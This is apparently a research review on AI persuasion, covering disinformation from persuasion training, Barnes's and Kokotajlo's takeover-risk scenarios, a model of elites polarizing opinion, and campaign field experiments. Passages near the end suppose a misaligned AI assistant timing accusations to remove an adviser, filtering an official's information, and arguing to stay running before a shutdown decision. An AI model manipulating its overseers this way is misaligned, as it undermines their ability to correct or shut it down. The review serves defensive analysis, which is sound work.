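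## The view that competition between AI persuaders does harm of its own

The third view is that competition between AI persuaders is itself harmful. Optimists and pessimists about AI persuasion disagree about whether anyone will manage to oppose a persuasive AI, but both think successful opposition would help. Two equally strong AI persuaders may leave average opinion unchanged and still make people worse informed, more wary of outsiders or harder to reason with. Such a society could be slower to notice a dangerous AI and less able to agree on what to do about it.

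### More disinformation for the same share of the vote

Competition could do harm by rewarding dishonesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. In the election task, a model used a candidate's real biography to write two campaign statements for that candidate. Another AI played 20 voters, who commented on the statements and chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning statement and, in one version, also on the voters' comments.

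In that version, Llama's statements beat the untrained model's about 55% of the time. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, the share of statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, according to an AI judge whose accuracy people had checked.

If two rival campaigns both trained their models this way, neither should gain many votes, but voters would read about a quarter more disinformation. This is an inference, because El and Zou trained each model against its own drafts, not against an opponent. The absolute increase is small, roughly one more misleading statement in every 75. On social media posts, Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

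### Groups that shut out rival AIs

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, is more concerned about how people would protect themselves. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), she notes that short messages from strangers rarely change anyone's mind, whereas friends and partners probably have much more influence. No campaign can give every voter a persuasive friend or partner, but an AI companion, tutor or assistant could come closer because it can spend hours a week with each person.

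Ideologies already compete for followers, and those that urge their followers to spread them tend to grow. Barnes thinks their growth is limited because followers pass ideas on imperfectly, so children often drift away from their parents' beliefs, and because true ideas still have some advantage. Persuasive AI could weaken both limits. A religious or political movement could give each child a tutor that patiently teaches its doctrine and answers every doubt.

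Parents who know that a rival movement's AI could win over their child have good reason to keep the child away from it. They might allow only AIs that share the family's views. Each family would be acting sensibly, but if most did this, groups with different views would stop hearing one another. In the extreme case, Barnes expects either completely isolated ideological groups or stable authoritarianism. Either outcome would make it hard for a society to correct its mistakes or to cooperate in handling a dangerous technology.

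Official efforts at counter-persuasion could make things worse. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, technology companies come under pressure to stop fake news, so they build systems that reply to misleading posts. They then improve the replies by measuring how well those replies change readers' minds. The result is very close to a propaganda machine for whatever the approved experts believe, right or wrong. Fear of disinformation also makes people more eager for technology that keeps their beliefs from changing.

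Her central scenario is milder. After ten years, authoritarian states control their populations more effectively and people in democracies are more divided. About 1% of people have given money to a cult that uses AI or regularly chat with an AI that promotes one. A reader of the document thought that AI could do serious harm even without AI companions or tutors. In the reader's view, if AI made censorship 100 times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, the ideologies with the best tools would spread and become more dogmatic.

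### Losing the chance to respond

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained how this kind of damage could contribute to a takeover. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he argued that people should worry about the date when they lose the ability to reduce the risk, which could be years before an AI seizes control. In one of his examples, an AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, and politics has become so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI developers to take the danger seriously. By the time a more capable AI appears, it is too late to prepare.

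A month later, Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) described the technology he had in mind, including software that tests messages on particular groups, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and coaches that tell a human persuader what to say next. Ideological groups would use these tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members loyal. If all the groups had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change, but Kokotajlo expected unequal access, which would leave fewer and stronger ideologies.

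One reader suggested that the number of ideologies could stay the same while each became "stickier", meaning harder to leave. Kokotajlo replied that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies. In the reader's version, the persuaders cancel out completely, since no ideology gains ground, but everyone becomes harder to reason with.

Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools and defences to both improve gradually, and the overall damage to public reasoning to be modest. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. But even modest damage would make a society worse at dealing with other dangers, so persuasion could raise the risk of a catastrophe without directly causing it.

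Barnes adds that once highly persuasive systems are common, the people who control them could take over any effort to certify which AIs are truthful. If most people already use truthful assistants by then, the assistants could protect them. The defence that optimists rely on might therefore work only if people adopt it early.

### Barnes's rough figures

Barnes guessed that the risk from persuasion, as a problem separate from alignment, was about a tenth as large as the risk from alignment failure. Because the two overlap, she also suggested dividing them another way, with perhaps a quarter of the catastrophes that look like alignment failures involving persuasion across a whole society.

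Suppose the risk from alignment failure is 10%. The first figure then implies a separate persuasion risk of about 1%. The second implies that society-wide persuasion would play a significant part in 2.5 of the 10 percentage points. The researcher who gave the 1-in-1,000 estimate judged the risk from persuasion to be about 100 times smaller than the risk from alignment failure.

None of these numbers comes from data. Barnes also gave estimates, which she called "very made-up", of what would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, given about $100 million of dedicated effort. She gave a 30% chance for AI assistants that users would trust as advisers and let filter much of their information, and the same chance for companions with the influence of a spouse. She gave 15% for an AI that could win the trust of half the people it talked to, even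 after they were warned that it might lie. These estimates don't cover whether anyone would build or adopt such systems.

### A model of elites who pay to shift opinion

Barnes and Kokotajlo describe what could happen but don't work out when a persuader would benefit from dividing the public. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) works this out with a mathematical model. In each period, an elite, such as a ruling party, chooses between two policies and needs at least half the public to support the one it wants. The elite can pay to shift opinion, and AI makes this cheaper. It doesn't know which policy it will want next, because circumstances change.

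Take a government that may or may not want tariffs. In each period, it tries to get the highest total from this sum:

**Value = benefit of getting its policy now − cost of shifting opinion now + discounted value of its position next period**

The cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so one large shift costs more than two small ones of the same total size. Suppose the cost is 10 × (shift)², with a 10-point shift written as 0.1. There are only two periods, getting the preferred policy is worth 1, and a benefit in the second period is worth 90% of the same benefit in the first.

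Suppose 30% of the public supports tariffs and the government opposes them. Most people already agree with the government, so it gets what it wants now without doing anything. But there is a 50% chance that it will want tariffs next period, and raising support from 30% to 50% would then cost 0.40. Raising support to 36% now would cost only about 0.04 and would cut the later cost of reaching 50% to about 0.20. This reduces the government's expected future cost by 0.45 × (0.40 − 0.20), or about 0.09, which is more than the initial cost of 0.04.

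The government persuades some people to disagree with its current policy because a more evenly divided public is easier to steer. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". He proves that, with an unlimited number of periods, a lone elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that opinion stays evenly split once it gets there.

Cheaper persuasion makes it worthwhile to shift opinion in more lopsided publics. If only 10% support tariffs, the government in the example leaves opinion alone, because dividing the public would cost more than it is worth. If the cost of persuasion halves, the government raises support to 22%.

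### What changes when there is a rival

Now suppose that a rival party takes power next period and always wants the opposite policy. The rival will pay to overturn a majority if this costs less than 1, the value of getting its policy. The largest shift it would pay for, which Kunievsky writes as Δ, satisfies:

**Cost of a shift of size Δ = benefit of getting the preferred policy**

In the example, 10 × Δ² = 1, so Δ is about 32 points. If the first government leaves support for tariffs at 30%, the rival can bring in tariffs whenever it wants them by paying 0.40, and the first government would get nothing next period, whatever happened. The first government does better by pushing support down to 18%, at a cost of about 0.14. Reaching 50% would then cost the rival as much as it could gain, so the rival leaves opinion alone.

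The country stays without tariffs, and there is a one-in-two chance that the first government will want that. That chance is worth 0.45 today, so the benefit justifies the move. Competition gives the government a reason to make the public more united instead of more divided. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock".

The effect of cheaper persuasion is less straightforward. In this table, support starts at 30% each time and the first government is against tariffs.

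| Cost of a 10-point shift | Support after a lone elite acts | Support after an elite with a rival acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 36% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 36% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 5% |
| 0.03 | 36% | 30% (no change) |

The lone elite's choice stays the same because its present and future costs fall together. With a rival, falling costs at first make the public more united, because the government has to push opinion further to deter the rival. Below a cost of 0.04, the government can't deter the rival, which could afford to win back even a unanimous public. The government therefore saves its money, and the rival moves support to 50% whenever it wants tariffs.

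Kunievsky used a computer to solve a version of the two-party model with many periods and found a similar pattern. High persuasion costs can keep the public united, but when costs are low enough, both parties push it towards an even split. Kunievsky concludes that competition could increase or reduce polarization, depending on persuasion costs and how predictable the future is. But if AI keeps making persuasion cheaper, the model gives little reason to expect rivalry to keep the public united.

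A united public isn't necessarily safer either. Suppose the policy is shutting down a dangerous AI instead of introducing tariffs. If a government has locked support for a shutdown at 5%, the public will be hard to win over even if new evidence shows that a shutdown is necessary. An evenly divided public would be easier to win over, including by anyone trying to keep the AI running.

### What the model leaves out

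Polarization in the model means only how evenly opinion is split. It doesn't account for how people feel about each other, so a friendly 50–50 disagreement counts as more polarized than a country where 95% despise the other 5%. Kunievsky also leaves out the harms of division itself, such as political violence.

In the model, the parties take turns, and only the one in power can persuade. Nobody hears both sides at once, and there are no journalists or AI defenders. Citizens don't look for information, and a true claim costs as much to spread as a false one. The model therefore can't show whether the defences optimists propose would work.

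The argument also assumes that opinion stays where the last government put it. In the contest with champion debaters, most of the AI's effect had faded five to ten months later. If opinion drifted back like that, a government would gain less from shifting it in advance and would have to keep paying to maintain a lock.

Finally, both parties in the model have equally good technology, disagree about everything and alternate in power regardless of what the public thinks. Real parties sometimes agree, and they can lose office for being unpopular. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that those who control AI models could decide which positions the models will argue for, so access to persuasion may be unequal.

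### When competition helps the listener

Competition between biased AIs can also work in the listener's favour. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a person who consults several AIs, each with aims different from the person's own. Under certain conditions, the person can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned AI.

Their main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' aims comes close to the person's aims. For example, a doctor might choose between three drugs with advice from three AIs, each built by a different drug company. All three value the patient's health, but each adds 0.3 points to its score for its own company's drug. When the doctor averages their scores, every drug gets the same bonus of 0.1, so the ranking depends only on the patient's health.

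The proofs hold even if the AIs don't report honest scores that can be averaged. Each developer decides in advance how its AI will talk to the user, knowing that the user will respond sensibly and that its competitors are making the same choice. In one version, the user tries all the AIs and then picks the most useful one. A developer whose AI pushes its own interests too hard risks losing the user to a competitor.

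Collina and colleagues also tested how easily a set of AIs meets the condition. They worded the same instructions in 100 different ways and had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each wording. The best weighted average of these judgements matched the target judgements substantially more closely than those from any single wording. This supports the idea that independent errors can offset each other, but it doesn't test whether people can resist skilled persuasion.

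The biases also have to point in different directions to cancel out. If all three companies' AIs exaggerated the benefits of taking drugs, averaging their scores would not correct the error. The closed groups that Barnes describes would lose the benefit too, because a family that allows only AIs with its own views never hears the competing biases that might have cancelled out. Such a family would probably choose its AI for loyalty instead of usefulness.

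### Were earlier fears overblown?

Barnes suspects that people tend to exaggerate this problem. In her view, most past warnings about declining public reasoning were wrong, and social media probably hasn't increased polarization. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. The propaganda studies she looked at typically found that propaganda shifted the vote by one or two percentage points, although many tested only a few minutes of television a week. People have also long been able to fake photographs, and this hasn't caused great harm. She concludes that claims of this kind need stronger evidence than usual.

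Some recent experiments also suggest that AI can bring political opponents closer together. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers gave a chatbot a party identity and had it disagree with members of its own party or agree with members of the other. According to the paper, these surprising conversations reduced polarization.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes a hostility test with real consequences. After a five-minute chat with an AI, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans had to choose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and spending the same time thinking about death.

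These studies show that conversations with AI don't always divide people. But the researchers assigned each person a chatbot, whereas Barnes worries about the AIs that people would choose for themselves and their children. Election campaigns also have little reason to build chatbots that make their opponents more likeable.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons why past experience may be a poor guide. The first is that distorting what a society believes used to take many willing helpers, and worse distortions provoked more opposition, but AI could replace the helpers. The second is that people used to have time to find new ways of checking claims, but AI may change what they see and hear faster than they can adapt. They might withdraw into AI-filtered bubbles where they rarely encounter an outside view.

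Forethought thinks the opposite could also happen, for example if people routinely used AI to trace where a claim came from. It explains why AI might break the pattern of false alarms, but doesn't show that this has started. Opinion polls might miss the change, because average views could stay the same while groups stopped listening to each other. A better test would track whether people choose AI assistants that share their politics, and whether they still change their minds when a rival's assistant is right.

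## Do opposing campaigns cancel out?

Human election campaigns have long opposed each other, so we can use them to check whether one persuader's effect offsets another's. Opposing messages do cancel out in some of the research, but in much of the rest, opinion stays flat because the messages had little effect in the first place.

If campaign messages fail because they are weak, rather than because rival messages cancel them out, we can learn little from their failure about what a much more persuasive AI could do, with or without a rival.

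### Opposing arguments in one sitting

The clearest evidence of cancellation comes from two experiments by political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, published in 2007 as *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. They studied framing, in which a message draws attention to one aspect of an issue, such as a policy's cost, so that people give it more weight when they form an opinion. One experiment was about a proposal to limit a city's growth, and the other was about whether to let an extremist group hold a rally.

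Chong and Druckman first had a separate group rate the strength of possible arguments. The strong argument for limiting urban growth was that it would protect open space, and the strong argument against was the economic cost. A weak argument was that ordinary voters know too little to decide such questions. In the main experiments, participants read arguments from one side, both sides or neither. The researchers also varied how strong the arguments were and how often each one appeared.

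A strong argument on its own moved opinion in the expected direction. When people read strong arguments from both sides, the effects cancelled out, leaving their average opinion close to that of people who had read none.

Weak arguments didn't pull opinion back from the side with strong ones, and sometimes they left people further towards that side than if nobody had replied. Repetition mattered much less than quality, so a side couldn't make up for a poor argument by repeating it.

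An AI defender that gives a weak rebuttal could therefore leave its user worse off than one that says nothing. The finding about repetition is more encouraging for defenders, but it may not apply to the contest with champion debaters, where the AI seems to have won by presenting many different facts rather than repeating one.

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004) that people who heard strong arguments from both sides tended to choose the position that matched their own general principles. That is better than confusion, but it helps only where a person's principles are enough to settle the question, which they aren't when an engineer has to decide whether a test log is genuine.

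### When the reply comes later

Outside the laboratory, people rarely hear both sides in one sitting. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented opposing arguments days or weeks apart, on issues including the Patriot Act, the law that expanded US surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks. Most people gave more weight to the argument they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Opposing messages that would have cancelled out if read together instead tilted opinion towards the later one.

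Chatbot experiments give a rough idea of how large that tilt could be. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect on their views remained. Suppose two equally persuasive chatbots each move a person by 10 points, in opposite directions and a month apart. By the second conversation, the first chatbot's effect has shrunk to 4 points, so the person ends up 6 points closer to the second chatbot's position than they were at the start, only because it spoke last.

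People who judged each message carefully as it arrived showed the opposite pattern. They formed more stable opinions, and the earlier argument influenced them more than the later one. Chong and Druckman later varied the timing and repetition of a reply in *Counterframing Effects* (2013), and found that its effect depended on how firmly people already held their opinions.

A persuader that controls the schedule can exploit either pattern. If a politician skims their reports, an AI assistant that wants an adviser gone can make its accusation just before the decision. If the politician thinks hard about every report, the assistant can make the accusation early, so that the politician has already formed an opinion by the time the adviser responds. Election campaigns have less control over timing, because everyone knows the date of the vote and both sides advertise in the final week.

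### Forty-nine experiments with real campaigns

Participants in laboratory studies read whatever the researcher gives them, and nothing is at stake. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) instead examined real American campaigns. It pooled 40 earlier field experiments on leaflets, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements, and added nine new studies. Most of them randomly assigned which voters a campaign contacted. The best estimate of the effect on how people voted in general elections was zero.

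The results differ by type of election and by timing. Primaries are elections to choose a party's candidate, and ballot measures are votes on a policy. The last column gives the range of values that fit the data.

| Setting | Average effect (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
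| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary elections | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The first row corresponds to about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. The average for primaries is imprecise, but all seven estimates behind it are positive.

Earlier research on personal contact was too imprecise to support firm conclusions, so Kalla and Broockman ran experiments with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door. Voters first filled in an online survey whose dozens of questions disguised its connection to the campaign. A canvasser then visited and gave either a persuasive message or a placebo. In the persuasive version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and compared the candidates' records on it. A later survey measured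 the difference between the two groups.

Voters missing the message cannot explain the zero effect, because canvassers delivered it to them in person. Incompetent canvassing cannot explain it either, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary.

Campaigns did seem to persuade voters in general elections under two conditions. One was that they contacted voters long before the vote and researchers measured the effect immediately. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing that began in late August raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points. That gain had disappeared by election day, and the same programme had no immediate effect on the race when it continued in the autumn. Television advertising by Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas moved opinion by about 5 points, but the effect disappeared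 within a week.

The other condition was that a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked hard to find the voters who would object to it. In one such case, letters shifted votes by about 4 points. The campaign had surveyed voters individually to find those it might persuade, which is hard to do on a large scale because most people don't answer surveys.

Working America used another method in 2016, running experiments early in the race to find which groups responded, then concentrating on those groups. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, past experience and intuition. The evidence comes from weaker study designs than their own experiments, and they warn that these exceptions could be statistical flukes.

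AI could make the second condition less rare, because a campaign could use it to hold thousands of exploratory conversations and learn who responds. Working America gained by choosing whom to talk to in this way. Tailoring an argument to the listener's personal details is a different technique, and it made little difference in the large British study.

### Why a zero is not evidence of cancellation

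Researchers in the 1940s and 1950s also concluded that campaigns have minimal effects. A common objection was that each side matched the other's efforts, so real effects did not show up in the final result. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect is similar, but their method rules out the simplest form of cancellation.

Suppose every voter in a district gets a Republican leaflet that lowers support for the Democrat from 50% to 45%, and the Democrat's own leaflet raises it by 5 points. A researcher has the Democrat's leaflet sent to a random half of the voters. Support is 50% among voters who get both leaflets and 45% among those who get only the Republican one. The experiment therefore shows an effect of 5 points, even though the two campaigns would cancel exactly if everyone received both leaflets. To hide the effect, the Republicans would have to send extra leaflets to the voters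 the researcher picked, and they don't know who those voters are.

Kalla and Broockman measured the effect of one more contact, late in a race that the news media and both parties were already contesting. No group of voters in their experiments saw an election with only one campaign, so the experiments can't show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning.

Several things could make an extra contact have no effect. The message might be weak in every setting, although the results from Ohio in August and from Philadelphia count against that. Voters might have received so many messages that another made no difference, but the great majority of those in Kalla and Broockman's studies had no other persuasive visit at their door. Kalla and Broockman prefer a third explanation, that by autumn voters have already absorbed as much as they care to from the news and rely on the party label for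 the rest. Fewer and fewer Americans hold views that conflict with their party's, so a campaign can tell them little that would make them switch.

Competition alone does not seem to make contact useless, since contact did have effects in primaries and ballot measures, most of which were closely fought. A 2016 canvass in North Carolina offers an even closer comparison. Canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then offered them leaflets about other contests. The conversations had no detectable effect on the two races they covered, but a leaflet seems to have raised support for a candidate in the nonpartisan state Supreme Court election by about 9 points, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17.

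For AI risk, the difference between these elections matters more than the average effect of zero. Whether to keep a particular AI system running is a question with no party label, so an engineer or minister deciding it is more like a voter reading about an unfamiliar ballot measure than a lifelong Democrat choosing a president. If attitudes to AI did split along party lines, people would be harder both to manipulate and to warn about AI.

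Opposition can also make people hard to move in either direction, an effect missed by simply adding up the two sides' pulls. Kalla and Broockman cite earlier work by Druckman in which hearing both sides of a debate limited and often eliminated framing effects. If someone already knows the main considerations, a message that stresses one of them has little effect. For a defender, this would be better than having the two pulls cancel out, because the defender would not have to answer every new message. But it would not protect listeners against evidence that is new to them, including evidence that an AI has made up.

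### Where one side advertises more

An earlier section suggested stopping one side's campaign to see whether its rival would surge. Nobody can do that in a real election, but American television advertising happens to create a similar test. Campaigns buy advertising by television market, which is a fixed group of counties, so neighbouring counties with similar voters can see very different amounts of it from each party if they are in different markets. The party that runs more advertisements should gain votes if advertisements work but usually cancel out, and gain nothing if they don't work.

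Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, compared counties across these boundaries and followed changes over time, using elections from 2000 to 2018. They found that advertising affects results, with much larger effects in lower-profile elections than in presidential ones. But the gains are modest. The researchers estimate that a campaign gains 0.2 points for every 1,000 advertisements it runs beyond its opponent's total, according to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?*

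Some of that may not be persuasion. Economists who used the same market boundaries found that advertising changes candidates' vote shares but leaves total turnout about the same. A party's advertisements could have this effect without changing anyone's mind, by encouraging its own supporters to vote and discouraging the other side's.

If opposing campaigns cancelled out perfectly, removing all advertising from both sides would also leave every result unchanged. Gordon and Hartmann (2013) estimated the effect of advertising in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, then calculated the outcome without it, keeping everything else the same. In 2000, three states would have gone to the other party, which was enough to change the winner. The two campaigns' advertisements had therefore not quite cancelled out, and the small imbalance was enough to matter because some states were nearly tied.

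News coverage can also be lopsided. Barari and a colleague compared leads in television news mentions with equivalent leads in advertising. In many races, especially for the House of Representatives, a lead in mentions was associated with a county vote share 2–3% higher, compared with 1–3% for advertising. These effects were larger close to election day, which is when Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact stops working.

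The two findings are compatible, because a lead over a rival across a county is a much bigger difference than one extra visit to a voter. The news result is also weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give, since candidates may get more coverage because they are doing well.

Opposing campaigns do cancel out, but the effect they cancel is only a couple of points. Suppose that each candidate runs 10,000 advertisements in the same market. While both continue, the net effect is zero. If one stopped, the other would gain about 2 points, assuming the estimate of 0.2 points per 1,000 advertisements holds for such a large gap. The stability of presidential elections probably owes more to voters who were never likely to change their vote than to this cancellation.

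Past elections therefore give little reassurance about a contest between two AI campaigns that could each move opinion by 10 points. The public would be safe only while both campaigns continued.

### When one side controls the channel

An American campaign can outspend its rival but cannot keep it off the air. Researchers have studied two countries where the government came much closer to doing that.

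*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse access to radio. During the last years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, the government controlled political broadcasting and used it to support its own side. Nazi support grew more slowly in places with better access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the broadcasts, and radio helped them in the campaign for the March election.

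The audience and the technology were nearly the same in both periods, but different people decided what went on air. The 1933 campaign was also unfair because the Nazis were attacking and arresting their opponents. But nationwide terror doesn't easily explain why the change was greater in places with better access to radio.

The Nazis couldn't persuade everyone even with a monopoly on broadcasting. Their later antisemitic propaganda was most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been low. Listeners' existing beliefs could counter the propaganda without any rival broadcasts. An isolated engineer might resist an AI in the same way if colleagues had already convinced them that it was dangerous, but there would be no such resistance if the AI's message fit what the engineer already suspected.

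Russia's 1999 parliamentary election shows what happens when voters can hear an opposing view in media dominated by one side. The government controlled or influenced every national television channel except NTV, which about three-quarters of the population could receive. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared election results in places with and without NTV's signal. Which places received it was largely a matter of luck, after accounting for other differences between them.

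Access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Individual viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition even after accounting for how they had planned to vote a month earlier, so the channel wasn't just attracting people who already opposed the government.

These effects are very large by American standards. At 0.2 points per 1,000 advertisements, a US campaign would need to run over 40,000 more advertisements than its rival to gain as much as the Russian government's party lost. One likely reason is that the party was only a few months old, so few voters could have had any settled loyalty to it. Another is that NTV offered information that the other channels left out, whereas one more American advertisement mostly repeats what voters have already heard. NTV's owner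 favoured the government's opponents, so the result shows the effect of a rival persuader rather than a disinterested fact-checker.

The Russian result supports the optimists' hope that an AI defender need not outnumber its opponents, because a single independent channel had a large effect although every other national channel favoured the government. The other side can point to the quarter of the country without the signal, where the government's message went largely unanswered on national television and viewers could not easily have known what they were missing. People also have to use an independent source once they have it, and most students in Beijing did not when researchers did no more than give them uncensored internet access.

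### Which conditions an AI contest could break

Opposing messages cancel when they are about equally strong, reach the same people and arrive at about the same time. National campaigns come close to this partly because each side can copy the other. If one party's chatbot worked, the other party could use a similar model before the next election, and both would be campaigning for the same polling day. Local races are more vulnerable to one-sided persuasion. Advertising already has larger effects in lower-profile elections, and a candidate for county sheriff may have nobody on staff who could set up a rival chatbot.

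When people have to answer an AI without AI help, the first condition to fail is that both sides are equally strong. Against the champion debaters, simple subtraction would leave the AI about 5 points ahead. The experiments on weak arguments suggest that this estimate could be too optimistic. A tired auditor's poor answer to a fluent, well-informed AI may not reduce the AI's effect, and could even increase it.

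Whether opposing campaigns have equal reach depends on who controls what their audience sees. An AI assistant that sorts an official's messages is in a position rather like that of a government that runs the national broadcaster. Its position is stronger in one respect, since Germans in 1933 at least knew who controlled the radio, while the official may not realize that the assistant is shaping what they see. For the official, the equivalent of NTV would be a source that the assistant can't edit, such as a regular meeting with the safety team or a second AI from another supplier. That source would need to provide information the assistant leaves out, which a second AI couldn't do if it read only the first one's summaries.

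Similar timing may be the easiest condition to restore. A safety team's warning in March could lose most of its effect by April, while a misaligned AI could wait to make its case until the afternoon when the company decides whether to keep a system running. Repeating the warning would help, but the team may not know when the decision is coming. The company could instead require both sides to present their cases at the same meeting before anyone decides, much as a court hears both parties before it rules. This would cause some delay, but it would recreate the conditions in which Chong and Druckman's strong arguments cancelled out, provided someone had a strong argument to make against the AI's.

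## Does AI persuasion work when people are free to ignore it?

Real campaigns could have small effects because people ignore them, as well as because rival campaigns cancel each other out. Inattention protects people even when nobody argues back, but it doesn't protect someone who already listens to an AI all day.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

To separate the two explanations, researchers need a persuader with no organised opponent and an audience that is free to ignore it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports an experiment that comes close to these conditions. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla (a co-author of the analysis of 49 campaign experiments) built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, with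 paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks.

For the 1,422 people in the main group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only when a conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, money or taxes, at most once per conversation and in no more than a sentence or two. The other two groups used an ordinary version of the chatbot. At the end, people in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

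The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have settled views, and it is relevant to many everyday topics. The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
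| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is very small. It is only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support is not distinguishable from zero at all. Counter-persuasion is unlikely to have cancelled out a larger effect, because nobody was campaigning on the other side, and the open conversation had about ten times the effect on people from the same pool.

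### Why covert persuasion did so little

Many participants never received the message. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the main group. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations.

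That accounts for only part of the gap. Covert persuasion moved the people who received it by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. This is twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. The researchers used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views changed no more.

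Some of the effect had probably faded by the final survey. In the 24 hours before that survey, about a quarter of participants had a conversation with an opening to raise the subject. Within this group, the estimated effect on those who received the message was 0.14 standard deviations. The group wasn't chosen at random, so the figure is only suggestive.

The chatbot also said only about 54 words on basic income in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI loses its lead over coached debaters when it has to write as briefly and slowly as they do.

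Taken at face value, these estimates divide the tenfold gap into three parts:

**0.36 ÷ 2.6 (brief remarks) ÷ 2 (fading) ÷ 2 (never receiving the message) ≈ 0.035**

The margins of error are too wide to rely on the exact split. But several different obstacles keep people from listening, and a persuader might overcome only some of them.

Users noticed the persuasion slightly. They rated their chatbot about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them than people with the ordinary chatbot did, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers conclude that a company that pushed harder would risk detection and lose customers. That is a deterrent for a company with millions of users, because somebody could survey them. But a single user is much less likely to recognise such a small difference, and the main group trusted and used the chatbot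 as much as the others did.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns could use AI on people who had not volunteered for a study. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put total spending on campaign advertising above $7 billion by late October, so AI-generated advertisements made up less than 3% of it, if the two counts are comparable.

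The advertisements had no obvious success. Republicans lost heavily, and party strategists told Javaid (2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*) that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings), won the Senate race in Texas.

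Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the persuasion experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that hold thousands of conversations a day using material the campaign has approved. The chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used them in his campaign even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

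In one such campaign, Tadepalli reports, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If a campaign with these rates texted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and between 170 and 340 would stay for an hour or more. If the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 10 points, average opinion among the 100,000 would shift by 0.17 points.

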